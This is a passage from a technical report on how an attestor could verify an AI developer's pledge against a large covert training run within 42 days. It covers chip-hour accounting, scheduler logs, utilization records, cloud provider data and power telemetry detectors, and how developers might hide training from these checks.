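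The proposal would remove most of the uncertainty about downtime and padded hours, but the hardware would need substantial development first. Petrie and colleagues also mention the open problem that a developer could smuggle in computation done elsewhere by disguising it as training data.

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya expects that totals, such as a model's total training FLOP, would not be enough to guard against covert development by a rival state. Cankaya wants evidence that identifies every individual piece of work, and includes resource accounting only as an additional defence. Totals seem more useful for the invented pledge, which mostly concerns domestic readers and forbids only one kind of large run. The attestor can use them to work out how much computing could be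 missing, and so how thorough the other checks have to be.

### How large a remainder the claim can tolerate

The attestor has to require a remainder below 6.9 percent, or below 3.4 percent if better software might let the chips sustain twice the assumed speed.

The developer could also combine unexplained hours with hours it had falsely declared as something else. Baker and colleagues discuss a similar problem, in which a cheat stays below the limit in each of two checks but exceeds it overall, and suggest setting each check's limit at half the real one. If the attestor's other tests can rule out half a forbidden run among the declared hours, the unexplained remainder must be too small for the other half. Together, the two precautions reduce the tolerable remainder to about 1.7 percent, or 1.7 million chip-hours.

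By this standard, the 2 percent in the table is slightly too much. The attestor could ask the developer to explain another 0.3 million chip-hours, or establish that the chips could not have run at twice the assumed speed. The margins are a matter of judgement, and another attestor might reasonably accept 2 percent. Five percent would be harder to defend, even though it is below the theoretical limit.

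The tolerable share depends heavily on the threshold and the length of the pledge. The next table gives the share of the cluster's chip-hours that one forbidden run would use, before any safety margin.

| Threshold | 42 days | 84 days | 365 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 0.69% | 0.34% | 0.08% |
| 10^25 FLOP | 6.9% | 3.4% | 0.79% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 69% | 34% | 7.9% |

With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the count alone would almost be enough to verify a 42-day pledge, because the forbidden run would take more than two thirds of the cluster. With a threshold of 10^24 and the same safety margins as before, the attestor could leave only 0.17 percent of chip time unaccounted for, or about two and a half minutes per chip per day. Ordinary gaps between jobs might well exceed that, so verifying the pledge would have to rely almost entirely on evidence about what each job was.

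A longer pledge is harder to certify because the unexplained hours accumulate while the forbidden run stays the same size. If 2 percent of the hours remain unexplained, they are enough for a run of 10^25 FLOP after about 145 days, and for two and a half such runs after a year.

Dividing the year into separate 42-day attestations wouldn't solve this, because the developer could save a partly trained model at the end of one period and continue training it in the next, and every attestation could still be correct. The invented pledge would allow this, since it counts only computation inside the 42 days. To renew its pledge credibly, a developer would need to let the attestor carry the remainder forward and count a run that spans periods as a single run.

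### Chips outside the perimeter

The count covers only chips inside the perimeter. Baker and colleagues treat the search for undeclared clusters as a separate task from accounting for declared ones, and even a perfect account of the declared clusters doesn't help find the others. Cankaya's system has the same limit. In an online discussion of the draft, *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a commenter objected that the system would fail if a government and its companies could build data centres without the verifier knowing. Cankaya agreed that this was a very important problem, but left it out of the proposal's scope and thought the solutions were more political than technical.

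When a company rents chips, its accounts usually record the payments, so an attestor with access to them can search for computing costs that don't belong to any listed cluster. These costs could be relatively small, however. At $2 per chip-hour, a rate from one of Baker and colleagues' cost estimates, the forbidden run would cost about $14 million to rent, while the listed chips would cost about $200 million over the same 42 days. The attestor would have to check fairly minor contracts, including those of subsidiaries, and ask the main cloud companies whether the developer had other accounts. Even this would miss a run by a partner company that used its own chips and later handed over the weights, because the developer might not have paid for any computing.

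## Reading scheduler logs and utilization records

The hypothetical developer attributes 93.8 million chip-hours to declared uses, based on figures from its job scheduler. The attestor compares the scheduler's log with the utilization records, which show whether the chips were working while they were assigned to a job. The attestor can't prove from these records what a job computed, but a large run missing from one source will often leave traces in the other.

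### What a scheduler records

An attestor is most likely to encounter two schedulers, Slurm and Kubernetes. According to *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, many AI clusters built like supercomputers use Slurm, while a growing number of data centres use Kubernetes, which runs software packaged in containers.

Slurm keeps a database of past jobs. SchedMD, the company behind Slurm, lists more than a hundred fields in its manual page for *sacct*, the command that reads the database. A job's entry gives the job number, the user, the account charged, the priority and the servers used. It also gives the times of submission, start and end, and shows whether the job completed, failed, reached its time limit or was preempted by a more urgent job. The entry lists the resources the user requested, which are minimums, separately from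 those the job received. An attestor should calculate chip-hours from the resources received. The job's name and comments are free text, so they can contain anything.

Slurm doesn't count AI chips unless the operator configures it to. SchedMD's *Trackable RESources (TRES)* lists ordinary processors, memory, energy and whole servers among the default resources, and gives AI chips as an example of one an operator can add. Even then, one setting makes every allocation of a resource appear as zero. Slurm also doesn't save the script that started a job unless the operator has turned this on. The script would be very useful to an attestor because it usually names the program that the job ran. The developer should therefore turn on both chip counting and script saving before the 42 days begin.

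In Kubernetes, users describe a pod, a group of containers that run together, and can specify the chips requested, a priority and any labels they like. Kubernetes doesn't keep a permanent history of finished pods, so the attestor depends on whatever separate logging the developer has set up. That logging can be good enough. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) studied two Shanghai AI Laboratory clusters, one running Slurm and the other Kubernetes, and drew on a scheduler database with each job's times, final status and requested resources.

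### Six invented jobs, as an attestor would read them

Suppose the developer hands over this extract, in which each server has eight chips.

| Job | Team | Label | Priority | Servers | Chips asked / held | Time | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7021 | Serving | chat-prod | High | 5,000 | 30,000 / 40,000 | Day 1, 00:00, onwards | Running |
| 7022 | Post-training | rl-code-a | High | 875 | 7,000 / 7,000 | Day 1, 00:00, to day 8, 00:00 | Timed out |
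| 7102 | Research | net-test | High | 2,000 | 16,000 / 16,000 | Day 5, 14:00 to 14:03 | Failed |
| 7155 | Research | data-prep | Normal | 250 | 0 / 0 | Day 6, 00:00, to day 11, 00:00 | Completed |
| 7190 | Post-training | rl-code-b | High | 875 | 7,000 / 7,000 | Day 8, 00:20, to day 15, 00:20 | Timed out |
| 7215 | Evaluation | base-9-step-41000 | Low | 1 | 4 / 4 | Day 9, 06:00 to 06:12 | Completed |

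Job 7021, the largest, used 40.3 million chip-hours if it ran for the whole period. That is more than half of the chip-hours the developer says went to customers. An attestor who calculated usage from the number of chips requested would get 30.2 million and leave about 10 million unexplained. The entry doesn't show what the job computed during those six weeks.

Jobs 7022 and 7190 look like one piece of work. They belong to the same team and hold the same number of chips, and the second started 20 minutes after the first reached a seven-day limit. Each used about 1.2 million chip-hours, far below the 6.9 million needed for the forbidden run. But if four more such jobs filled the rest of the period, the series would use about 7.0 million. The pledge treats jobs that pass weights to one another as a single run, and it permits reinforcement-learning training of any size. The developer's compliance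 would then depend on whether the "rl-code" label is accurate.

Job 7102 used only 800 chip-hours, but somebody tried to run it on 16,000 chips. It may have been a network test, as the label suggests, and high priority may have been the only way to get so many chips at once. It might also have been the failed start of a large training run. The attestor should look for a later job of similar size that didn't fail.

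Job 7155 apparently used no chips, but it held 250 servers for five days. If it had exclusive use of them, nobody else could use their 2,000 chips during that time, a total of 240,000 chip-hours. The job may have been preparing data on ordinary processors, or the scheduler may not have been counting chips.

Job 7215 used less than one chip-hour, but it may be the most revealing of the six. Its label suggests that somebody tested a base model after 41,000 steps of training, but the extract contains no job that trained a model called base-9. Developers test models repeatedly during pretraining, so a hidden run would probably produce many small jobs like this. A possible innocent explanation is that the developer saved that version before the period began. The date on the weights file would help to settle this.

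What the log shows also depends on how the developer exports it. According to SchedMD, the export command by default covers only the cluster it is run on, starts at midnight of the current day, and shows only the latest entry for each job number. When hardware fails, a scheduler can restart a job under its old number, and the default output then omits the earlier attempts. This could conceal a lot of computing. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024), a study of two clusters at Meta, describes a job on 1,024 chips that restarted 35 times. The attestor should ask for every attempt by every user on every cluster, and preferably watch someone run the query.

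### Whether the chips were working

A job can hold a chip without using it. Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, measured how often this happened on a university cluster of 756 chips over 31 days in February and March 2026. They took readings from each chip every second and matched them to Slurm's records. In jobs that lasted at least two hours, the chips were active 61 percent of the time. For another 24 percent, no program was loaded on the chip, for example because the job was still downloading a model. For the remaining 15 percent, a program was loaded but did almost nothing for at least five seconds at a time.

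A commercial developer probably leaves its chips idle less often than a university does. But if the records are genuine, any idle time makes the attestor's work easier, because an idle chip can't have been training a hidden model. For job 7155, records showing that the 2,000 chips were idle for five days would support the developer's label.

The attestor has to check what a utilization figure measures. On the two Shanghai clusters, median "GPU utilization" was 97 and 99 percent, while the chips' processing units were active only about 40 percent of the time. The higher figures mainly show that something was running on the chip, even if it used little of the chip. If the attestor suspects a developer of exaggerating how many hours its jobs needed, and the developer has kept only this kind of figure, it can't use the figure to show that the jobs were inefficient.

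Power readings can also mislead. In one job that Lei and colleagues examined, the chip drew about 110 watts while a program was loaded but idle, compared with about 35 watts after the program ended. Raised power draw is therefore evidence that a program was loaded, but not that it was computing.

Keeping second-by-second records takes little processing time or storage. The software used less than 0.05 percent of the processor's time and produced 20 to 100 megabytes per server per day, which would be roughly 10 to 50 terabytes for 12,500 servers over 42 days. The researchers let users opt out of having their jobs recorded, and they discarded readings that they couldn't reliably match to a job. An attestor would have to change both choices. Discarding unmatched readings is reasonable in research on energy use, but an attestor would be particularly interested in activity that doesn't match any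 job.

Some operators can record far more than this. *ARGUS* (2026), a tracing system for clusters of over 10,000 chips, works inside each training process. It samples which functions the program is calling, times each phase of training on the chip, and logs the start and duration of every small program the chip executes. These traces could help confirm that a declared training job was what the developer said it was. They wouldn't help find an undeclared job that ran without the tracing software, and they could also reveal a good deal about how the developer trains its models.

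### How real clusters divide their time

The Shanghai and Meta studies show how unevenly jobs share a cluster. Shanghai's data cover March to August 2023, and Meta's cover 11 months.

| Cluster | Chips | Jobs using AI chips | What took most of the chip time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai, Seren | 2,288 | 664,000 | Pretraining: 69.5% of time, 0.9% of jobs |
| Shanghai, Kalos | 2,416 | 20,000 | Pretraining: 94.0% of time, 3.2% of jobs |
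| Meta, general research | 16,000 | 4 million on both Meta clusters | Jobs on 256 or more chips: over 66% of time |
| Meta, mainly vision research | 8,000 | (see above) | Jobs on 256 or more chips: over 52% of time |

On Kalos, an attestor could have covered 94 percent of the chip time by reading about 640 pretraining entries. Evaluation jobs made up 92.9 percent of the entries but used 0.8 percent of the time. The sensible approach is to examine each large job and a random sample of the small ones.

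The attestor can't ignore small jobs entirely. On Meta's clusters, over 90 percent of jobs used less than one server, and together they took up less than 10 percent of the chip time. Ten percent of the invented cluster's time would be 10 million chip-hours, more than enough for the forbidden run. Hiding a run this way would be awkward, though, because it would take more than 860 small jobs working together for six weeks, and the attestor could look for them by sorting the log by user and start time.

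Attestors need to examine failed jobs as closely as successful ones, because they could miss most of the computing if they looked only at completed jobs. A failed job may have trained a model for days and saved its progress before it stopped. In Shanghai, about 40 percent of jobs failed, and the jobs that completed used only 20 to 30 percent of the chip time. On Meta's larger cluster, 60 percent of jobs completed, 24 percent failed and 10 percent were stopped to make room for more urgent work.

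Frequent failures also make a large run harder to hide. Kokolis and colleagues measured 6.5 failures per thousand server-days on one cluster and 2.3 on the other. At those rates, a six-week run on 6,900 chips would fail between 85 and 235 times. Newer hardware may be more reliable, but such a run would probably still leave records of many restarts, repairs and displaced jobs. The developer would have to remove these as well as the records of the job itself.

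Meta's figures also suggest that a developer might struggle to account for 98 percent of its chip-hours. The two clusters averaged 83 and 85 percent utilization, even though the researchers describe them as fully loaded. If the hypothetical cluster lost 15 percent of its time to gaps between jobs and the like, that would be about 15 million chip-hours, enough for two forbidden runs. The developer would need utilization records to show that the chips were idle during those hours.

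These proportions may not apply to a large commercial developer in 2026. The Shanghai laboratory served customers from a separate cluster, and reinforcement-learning training was a smaller part of the work in 2023. The uneven division between large and small jobs seems more likely to have lasted than the exact share for pretraining.

### Checking the labels

The developer's staff write the job labels, which are unreliable even when nobody is trying to deceive. The Shanghai study sorted jobs by the division that ran them and by details such as their names, but some remained unclassified. Lei and colleagues searched the job records for keywords and considered the results suitable only for coarse grouping. People can also change some Slurm entries later, including a job's comment and one of its exit codes. An earlier copy of the database would reveal such changes, if the attestor can be sure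 the copy is genuine.

An attestor can test a job's declared type better by comparing the job with others of that type than by reading its name. In Shanghai, evaluation jobs typically used fewer than four chips, while pretraining jobs often used more than 100. If the developer's log contained an evaluation job that held 3,000 chips for a week, the attestor would want to see the code and the results. Size doesn't always reveal a job's type, however, because debugging jobs in Shanghai came in all sizes.

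Storage logs provide another check. Training jobs regularly save their progress so that they can recover from a failure, and Kokolis and colleagues found that larger jobs typically did this every hour. In a common form of training, each save takes up 2 bytes for every weight in the model, plus 12 bytes for the optimizer, the software that decides how far to adjust that weight. For a model with 123 billion weights, this comes to roughly 1.7 terabytes. Inference doesn't change the weights, so an inference job has little reason to save them again, and one that wrote a terabyte or more every hour would look very much like training.

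### Long reservations and chips that change hands

A job that holds 40,000 chips for six weeks can take up just one line in the Slurm log. Slurm can also record the steps within a job, but only if staff start them through Slurm. Many teams instead reserve a block of chips and let another program divide up the work, so the attestor needs that program's log too. If that log accounts for 33,000 chips and Slurm's shows 40,000, the developer has to explain the other 7,000, which would be enough for a forbidden run.

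A time limit on jobs would make this easier. Meta's clusters stopped every job after seven days, so even a long training run produced a new log entry at least once a week. The invented developer could adopt the same rule for the 42 days, perhaps with an exception for jobs that serve customers, which restarts might interrupt.

The chips reserved for customers may also do other work when demand is low. Suppose demand for job 7021 halves for eight hours every night. Over 42 days, the spare capacity would be 6.7 million chip-hours, nearly as much as the forbidden run needs. A developer could train on those chips each night and save the model before demand rose again. The scheduler would still show a single serving job.

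To detect this, the attestor can compare chip activity with customer traffic hour by hour. Guo and Tomlinson describe an AI gateway, the system through which customers' requests enter a data centre, and say that one of its functions is to track token consumption. (Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.) If the number of tokens fell by half every night while the chips stayed equally busy, the chips were probably doing something other than serving customers. The developer controls the gateway's records too, but inflating them consistently would be hard because they should match customers' bills.

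A serving job that is never idle is also worth asking about. Lei and colleagues replayed request patterns from OpenAI, Qwen and Azure services on their own chips, and found that 7 to 65 percent of the energy was used while a program was loaded but inactive. The developer might be filling quiet hours with less urgent customer requests, but the gateway should also show those requests.

### Deleted logs and separate schedulers

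Slurm keeps job entries indefinitely by default, but operators can set it to delete them. According to SchedMD's *slurmdbd.conf*, which documents the database's settings, they can set limits as short as a few hours, and Slurm doesn't archive deleted entries unless the operator asks it to. Operators can now delete saved scripts separately. A message on SchedMD's mailing list, *Purging of job_script and job_env from the database in 26.05*, welcomes the new options for this because saved scripts used to accumulate without limit and could slow the database down. A developer may therefore have good reasons to delete evidence that an attestor wants, so the two sides should agree before the attestation period begins on what to keep.

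Deleting the entries for individual jobs doesn't delete Slurm's overall totals, which have a separate retention period. If the totals show 18 million chip-hours in a week and the surviving entries add up to 15 million, the attestor knows that 3 million are missing, but not what they were used for. The developer would also need to explain any block of missing job numbers.

A developer with several schedulers could hand over one complete log and omit another. In Shanghai, the two clusters in the study used different schedulers, customer service ran elsewhere, and other clusters handled subjects such as autonomous driving. The attestor should start from the list of chips and, for every hour of the period, match each server to a scheduler or record it as under repair. A server missing from every scheduler's log might be new or broken, or it might have hosted a forbidden run. If two schedulers'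 logs list the same server for the same hour, one log is probably wrong, and the developer may be counting that hour twice.

Staff with enough access can also start a program on a server without using the scheduler. The server would then appear idle in the scheduler log while the utilization records showed activity, or at least power use well above the idle level. Short mismatches may only be maintenance, but several thousand chips active together for days with no logged job would be hard to explain innocently.

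### What cloud providers can confirm

When a developer rents its chips, the cloud company can give the attestor technical data as well as invoices. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) explain in *Governing Through the Cloud* that providers have at least basic data on how customers use the hardware, and often collect more to improve their services or meet legal duties. Heim and colleagues think providers could probably develop ways to detect that a customer is training a frontier model and to estimate how much computation it takes, but warn that making these methods hard to evade remains a challenge.

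Without access to a developer's code and data, a provider can't currently verify what data a model was trained on or whether the developer ran a particular evaluation. A developer that rents whole servers and runs its own scheduler may not share its job labels either. The provider is therefore most useful for checking simpler claims. For example, if the developer's log shows 3,000 rented chips idle over a weekend, the provider may have its own readings of whether those servers were busy.

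Checking a developer's log against its cloud provider's records works only if the provider is independent. Heim and colleagues point out that some AI companies run their own data centres or have exclusive partnerships with a cloud company. A developer that owned all 100,000 of its chips would have no provider's records to compare. Amazon and Google rent computing to Anthropic and have also invested in it, so they might not welcome a finding that Anthropic had broken a pledge. Their bills and readings would still be better evidence than the developer's log alone, because a false record would require a second company's cooperation.

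Attestors also have few public examples of honest records from large modern clusters. A 2026 proposal would have publicly funded clusters publish chip readings from their own AI work, labelled by type of work, and develop common measurement standards from them. It suggests starting with Alps, a Swiss cluster with more than 10,000 AI chips, on which researchers are developing an open model. The proposal acknowledges that voluntary publication would mostly cover organisations that nobody suspects. The readings could still give attestors a baseline, although a public research cluster would probably have little customer traffic, which accounts for most of the invented developer's chip-hours.

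## Telling training from inference by power and chip telemetry

According to the scheduler log, job 7021 spent six weeks serving customers on 40,000 chips. The developer's own staff labeled the job, so the attestor needs evidence that doesn't depend on their label. Training a model and serving customers place different demands on a chip, which show in its power draw, temperature and memory use. These readings, called telemetry, don't reveal a model's weights or training data, so a developer may share them more readily than its code.

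### Why training looks different

To answer a customer, the chips run a forward pass, in which the model takes in text and produces the next fragment. Training runs the same forward pass, then a backward pass to work out how each weight should change. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a given amount of text takes about three times as much as inference on it. The optimizer then changes the weights. This step mostly moves numbers in and out of memory, and the chip's power draw dips briefly.

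*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) argues that a developer can shift this extra energy use around but can't eliminate it without giving up the weight updates. But an attestor can't just look for three times the energy, because power readings don't show how much text the chips processed.

Large training runs also draw power in a regular cycle. Each chip works on its own share of the data, then all the chips exchange their results before any starts the next step. With thousands of chips doing this together, the power draw of a whole building rises and falls every second or every few seconds. Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, assume that the high-power phase takes up 55 to 80 percent of each cycle.

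Estimates of the size of the swing vary widely. In Ko and Zhu's model, power falls by about 30 percent during the exchange, while *EasyRider* (2026), a proposal for hardware that smooths these swings, reports that large clusters may shed 80 to 95 percent of their load in a fraction of a second. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) describes the exchange as a brief spike in power rather than a drop. All three agree that the pattern repeats regularly, which is mainly what the attestor needs. In a forbidden run drawing about 10 megawatts, a 30 percent swing would be about 3 megawatts.

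The rhythm could also help the attestor find a run that the developer has split between sites. According to the SCADA paper, when one job runs on several campuses, the same cycle appears in the power draw of each. An attestor with a meter at every site could look for matching cycles.

Inference for customers has no common cycle of this kind, because requests arrive at different times and the serving software constantly adds new requests to a chip's batch and removes finished ones. But *AI Load Dynamics* (2025) notes that bursts of requests can make a chip alternate between idling and running near its peak, so power swings alone aren't enough to identify training.

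### Three places to take a reading

An attestor can take readings inside the chip, on the cable that powers it, or on the building's electricity supply. Rahman and Tajdari used nine counters built into Nvidia's chips. The counters measure power, temperature, memory in use, how busy the chip and its memory are, two clock speeds, and the data moving in and out. They read the counters once a second, which didn't measurably slow the chips' work.

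They made 1,404 runs on nine chip models, from a laptop chip to Nvidia's B200 for data centres. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as scientific simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. They used the records to build a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new ones, and applied it to 30-second windows of data.

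The classifier correctly labelled 98.2 percent of the windows as training or not. It identified 98.9 percent of the training windows and mislabelled 3.06 percent of the others as training. These figures cover nearly all the runs, including hundreds in which the researchers disguised the training. On undisguised work, the classifier made no errors when it had been trained on examples from the same chip model, and it was more than 99 percent accurate on chip models it had not been trained on.

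The classifier relied heavily on how the readings changed over time. Rahman and Tajdari also tried a simpler test based only on how much a chip calculates for each piece of data it fetches from memory. That test would have wrongly flagged 101 of 286 non-training set-ups as training, about a third, because they fell within the range typical of training.

The main weakness of the counters is that software on the monitored machine reads them. A cloud company checking on a customer controls this software, but a developer that owns its chips could report false values. The results assume that it can't. Preventing false reports would require tamper-resistant hardware, which *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes as an open research problem.

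A probe on the power cable doesn't depend on the developer's software. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the cables supplying a single Nvidia H200 chip and took ten million readings a second for five seconds at a time. They made 930 recordings of 17 openly available language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier told training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97 percent accuracy, even for language models that weren't in its training data. The optimizer's update was the clearest sign of training.

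Gargiulo and Kulp got almost the same accuracy, about 95 percent, when they kept only one reading in 256, so an attestor might manage with slower equipment. Fitting the probes is harder because somebody has to open the servers, but the attestor could fit them to just a sample of chips. As with the serial-number checks, about 60 randomly chosen chips would be enough, because they would have about a 99 percent chance of including one from a forbidden run on 6,900 chips, provided the developer didn't know where the probes were.

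A meter on the power supply of a building or rack is easier to install and to protect from tampering. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method for finding the training rhythm in such a meter's readings. The method divides a five-minute recording into overlapping 16-second pieces and measures the strength of each rhythm between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second. It then searches for a strong rhythm that persists from piece to piece and changes speed only gradually.

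The method has to allow for changes of speed because overheated chips and congested network links slow real runs down. A simple test for a fixed rhythm detected 98 percent of perfectly steady runs but only 23 percent of runs with a moderately variable rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues' method detected at least 96 percent at every level of variation they tried, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. It needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second, so monthly electricity bills are useless for this purpose. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33 percent.

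These detection rates, including the 96 percent figure, are all predictions based on simulated power readings. Kimpson and colleagues simulated training with Ko and Zhu's model, which draws on published measurements, but Ko and Zhu couldn't test it against real facilities because operators keep such data private. Kimpson and colleagues built their own simulation of serving customers and haven't checked it against real measurements. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026), a study of risks to the electricity grid, also mentions the lack of real data on these fluctuations. Kimpson and colleagues plan to measure real training on many chips with an external meter, but don't yet have the equipment.

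### What hiding achieved, and what it cost

All three teams also tried to hide training from their own detectors. The table shows how the detectors did against the most successful concealment in each study.

| Reading | Detected despite the best concealment | Cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Nine counters in the chip | 43% for the hardest group of disguises; 87% for the other group designed with inside knowledge of the classifier | No overall figure |
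| Probe on the power cable | 48–88% of recordings; at least 98% with an extra rule | 28–69% of training speed, across four disguises |
| Meter on the supply (simulated) | 27% of five-minute windows; 87% of runs within a day | 93% more computing for the same result |

Once Rahman and Tajdari had added examples of a disguise to their classifier's training data, it detected that disguise every time. Against disguises it hadn't seen, it averaged 95.2 percent, or 92.2 percent including those designed by an evader with a copy of an earlier version of the classifier. (Gargiulo and Kulp give 98.2 percent for unseen disguises, but that is the accuracy over the whole collection.) The disguises designed with a copy were the hardest group to detect, so an attestor should probably keep the exact classifier secret from the developer, even if the general method is public.

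Combining readings should also help. On a desktop computer, Rahman and Tajdari compared the AI chip's counters with a meter at the wall socket. Several disguises made the CPU work much harder. The AI chip's counters didn't show this, but power use outside the chip rose from about 70 or 80 watts to around 200.

Kimpson and colleagues' most effective concealment made the model learn less from the same amount of computing, without slowing the chips down. Another method needed 267 percent more computing and hid less. At the 93 percent rate, the invented developer would need about 13.4 million chip-hours to match an open run of 6.9 million. It would then have to account for nearly twice as many chip-hours, so the meter also makes compute accounting more effective.

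The researchers measured this overhead by training a very small model, with 30 million weights, on a single chip. When they tuned the training settings to suit the evader, the overhead fell from 93 to 81 percent. Nobody has published an equivalent figure for a frontier model, and a developer with a lot at stake might accept the overhead.

### How much computing, and which kind of training

Power readings are better at showing that training happened than at measuring how much. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, examined the question of amount separately. They start from a simple relationship:

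power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

A power meter measures only total consumption. Because the energy per operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, the same reading can come from a few operations that each use a lot of energy or many that each use little. Using measurements on Nvidia's A100, the researchers calculated the most hidden work that could be consistent with a power record. In the worst case, it was 1.16 times the chips' entire declared capacity, which is possible because chips process some number formats faster than others. With the strictest extra conditions, which included re-running the declared work, it fell to 0.059 times that capacity.

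Even 0.059 would be too much for the 42-day pledge. If each of the 100,000 chips had a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, 0.059 of their capacity over the 42 days would be about 2 × 10^25 operations, twice the size of the forbidden run. The attestor should therefore rely on compute accounting to measure the amount of computation and use power readings to check the kind of work.

The pledge also allows fine-tuning, reinforcement-learning training and smaller experiments. A meter on the whole site would detect these too, and could raise the alarm every day while the developer kept its promise. Metering only the racks that are supposed to serve customers makes more sense, because any training there would be unexpected. These racks account for 71.0 million of the 93.8 million declared chip-hours.

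A run hidden among the serving chips might still be too small a part of the load to detect. A forbidden run lasting the full 42 days would occupy about 17 percent of job 7021's 40,000 chips. Kimpson and colleagues' detector found every run that made up at least 20 percent of the AI load, but they didn't test smaller shares, and the rest of the load in that test was smaller training jobs. A run that finished in two weeks would need about half of the 40,000 chips and should be easier to find. Metering groups of racks separately would also help, because the run would make up more of the load on some meters.

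Telemetry is much less useful for the other 22.8 million declared chip-hours, which could contain three forbidden runs. None of the three detectors is designed to distinguish pretraining from permitted kinds of training. In Ko and Zhu's model, fine-tuning usually has a slower rhythm than other training, but the two ranges overlap. To tell pretraining from permitted training, the attestor has to look at code, storage logs and saved models.

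### When most alarms are false

Even with a false-alarm rate of 3.06 percent, most alarms will be false if training is rare enough. Suppose the attestor examines 100,000 windows from chips that are supposed to be serving customers, and 1,000 of those windows are really training. At Rahman and Tajdari's rates, the classifier would flag 989 of the training windows and about 3,029 of the other 99,000. Only about one in four of the 4,018 alarms would be real. In the researchers' own data, where more than half of the runs were training, 97 percent of alarms were correct.

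If the developer is honest and no serving chip is training, every alarm is false. The 71.0 million chip-hours contain about 8.5 billion windows of 30 seconds, and the classifier would wrongly flag about 260 million of them, which is too many to investigate one by one.

Repeated observation can greatly reduce the number of false alarms. Suppose the 100,000 windows come from separate jobs, and the attestor takes three windows from each job instead of one, reacting only if the classifier flags all three. If the classifier's mistakes were independent, the chance of it wrongly flagging all three windows from a non-training job would be 0.0306³, or about 1 in 35,000. The attestor would still catch about 967 of the 1,000 training jobs, with about three false alarms from the rest.

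In practice the mistakes won't be independent, because windows from one job share the same model, software and customers. A serving job that resembles training now will probably resemble it half a minute later. At worst, the classifier would flag the same 3.06 percent of jobs every time, and the attestor would still have about 3,000 false alarms, however many windows it checked per job.

Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that didn't train a model, including a steady pulse of customer requests, a non-AI program that repeats the same calculation, and a chip's power controller switching back and forth. Each of their three decision rules classified all five as training in at least 97 percent of recordings. A facility with such a load could set off false alarms for weeks. The researchers suggest keeping a list of each facility's known rhythms, as astronomers do when they search for gravitational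 waves.

Dependence between windows also helps a developer hide a run. The best concealment method hid the run in 73 percent of five-minute windows. In the simulations, 13 percent of runs escaped detection in all 288 windows of a day, because at some speeds a run was hard to see in nearly every window. If the windows were independent, the probability of escaping all of them would be practically zero. The attestor also can't treat one flagged window as proof of a large training run, because with a 1 percent false-alarm rate, a site without one would produce about three flagged windows a day.

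Kimpson and colleagues therefore combine the evidence from successive windows. They compare each window's score with those of 5,000 simulated windows from a site without a large training run, and calculate *p*, roughly the share that scored at least as high. They then compute 1/(2√*p*) for each window and keep a running product of these values through the day. A window that outscores all 5,000 multiplies the product by about 35, while a typical window multiplies it by about 0.7. The alarm goes off when the product passes 1,000, so two windows in a row that outscore all the simulated ones can be enough to trigger it.

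The total should have at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing 1,000 if there is no large training run, no matter how long the attestor watches. In 2,000 simulated days without such a run, the total passed 1,000 three times. The test caught 44 percent of the best-hidden runs within an hour, 75 percent within six hours and 87 percent within a day. For nearly all of the remaining 13 percent, watching longer wouldn't have helped, because the evidence against them wasn't growing.

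The limit on false alarms assumes that windows are independent when no large run is present, which may not hold at a real site. An attestor would first have to measure the site's normal pattern, ideally during a period when other evidence shows that no training took place. After that, an alarm would be a good reason to examine a job more closely. A serving job that kept raising alarms and also saved a terabyte of data every hour would need a thorough explanation from the developer.

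### From eight chips to a hundred thousand

Training on a large cluster may be easier to detect than the small experiments suggest. Kimpson and colleagues found that on a single A100 the training rhythm changed the power draw by only a few watts out of about 370, because a lone chip has no other chips to exchange results with. When *N* chips work in step, their combined power swings grow in proportion to *N*, while unrelated fluctuations grow roughly as √*N*. Across 10,000 chips, the common rhythm would be 10,000 times as strong as on one chip, but the unrelated fluctuations only about 100 times as strong. Rahman and Tajdari also found disguised training easier to detect on several chips than on one, catching at least 99.6 percent of it, though they tested at most eight chips.

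The evidence has a bigger gap on inference for customers. Rahman and Tajdari didn't test a system that serves many users at once, which is what most of the invented developer's chips do. In Gargiulo and Kulp's inference recordings, the models read prompts but never wrote answers. The false-alarm rate on a real service could be much higher or lower than 3 percent. Each of Gargiulo and Kulp's training recordings also contained at least one complete weight update. A large run might go longer than five seconds between updates, in which case an attestor would need longer recordings.

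Rahman and Tajdari tested only Nvidia chips and mention Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium among those that future work should cover. Anthropic buys much of its computing from Google and Amazon, so its attestor might need a new classifier before starting.

Data-centre operators also have good reason to smooth out the regular power swings that a building's meter could otherwise detect, because large swings can disturb the electricity grid. *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (2026) lists software adjustments, changes to chip firmware, and batteries or capacitors in the racks as ways to do this. The meter might then show an almost steady load even during a declared training run.

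Kimpson and colleagues didn't simulate storage large enough to flatten the load completely. They suggest placing the meter between the storage and the chips, or measuring the storage itself, which has to charge and discharge in time with the training. If the batteries are inside the racks, the attestor also needs access to the racks.

### Training without a common rhythm

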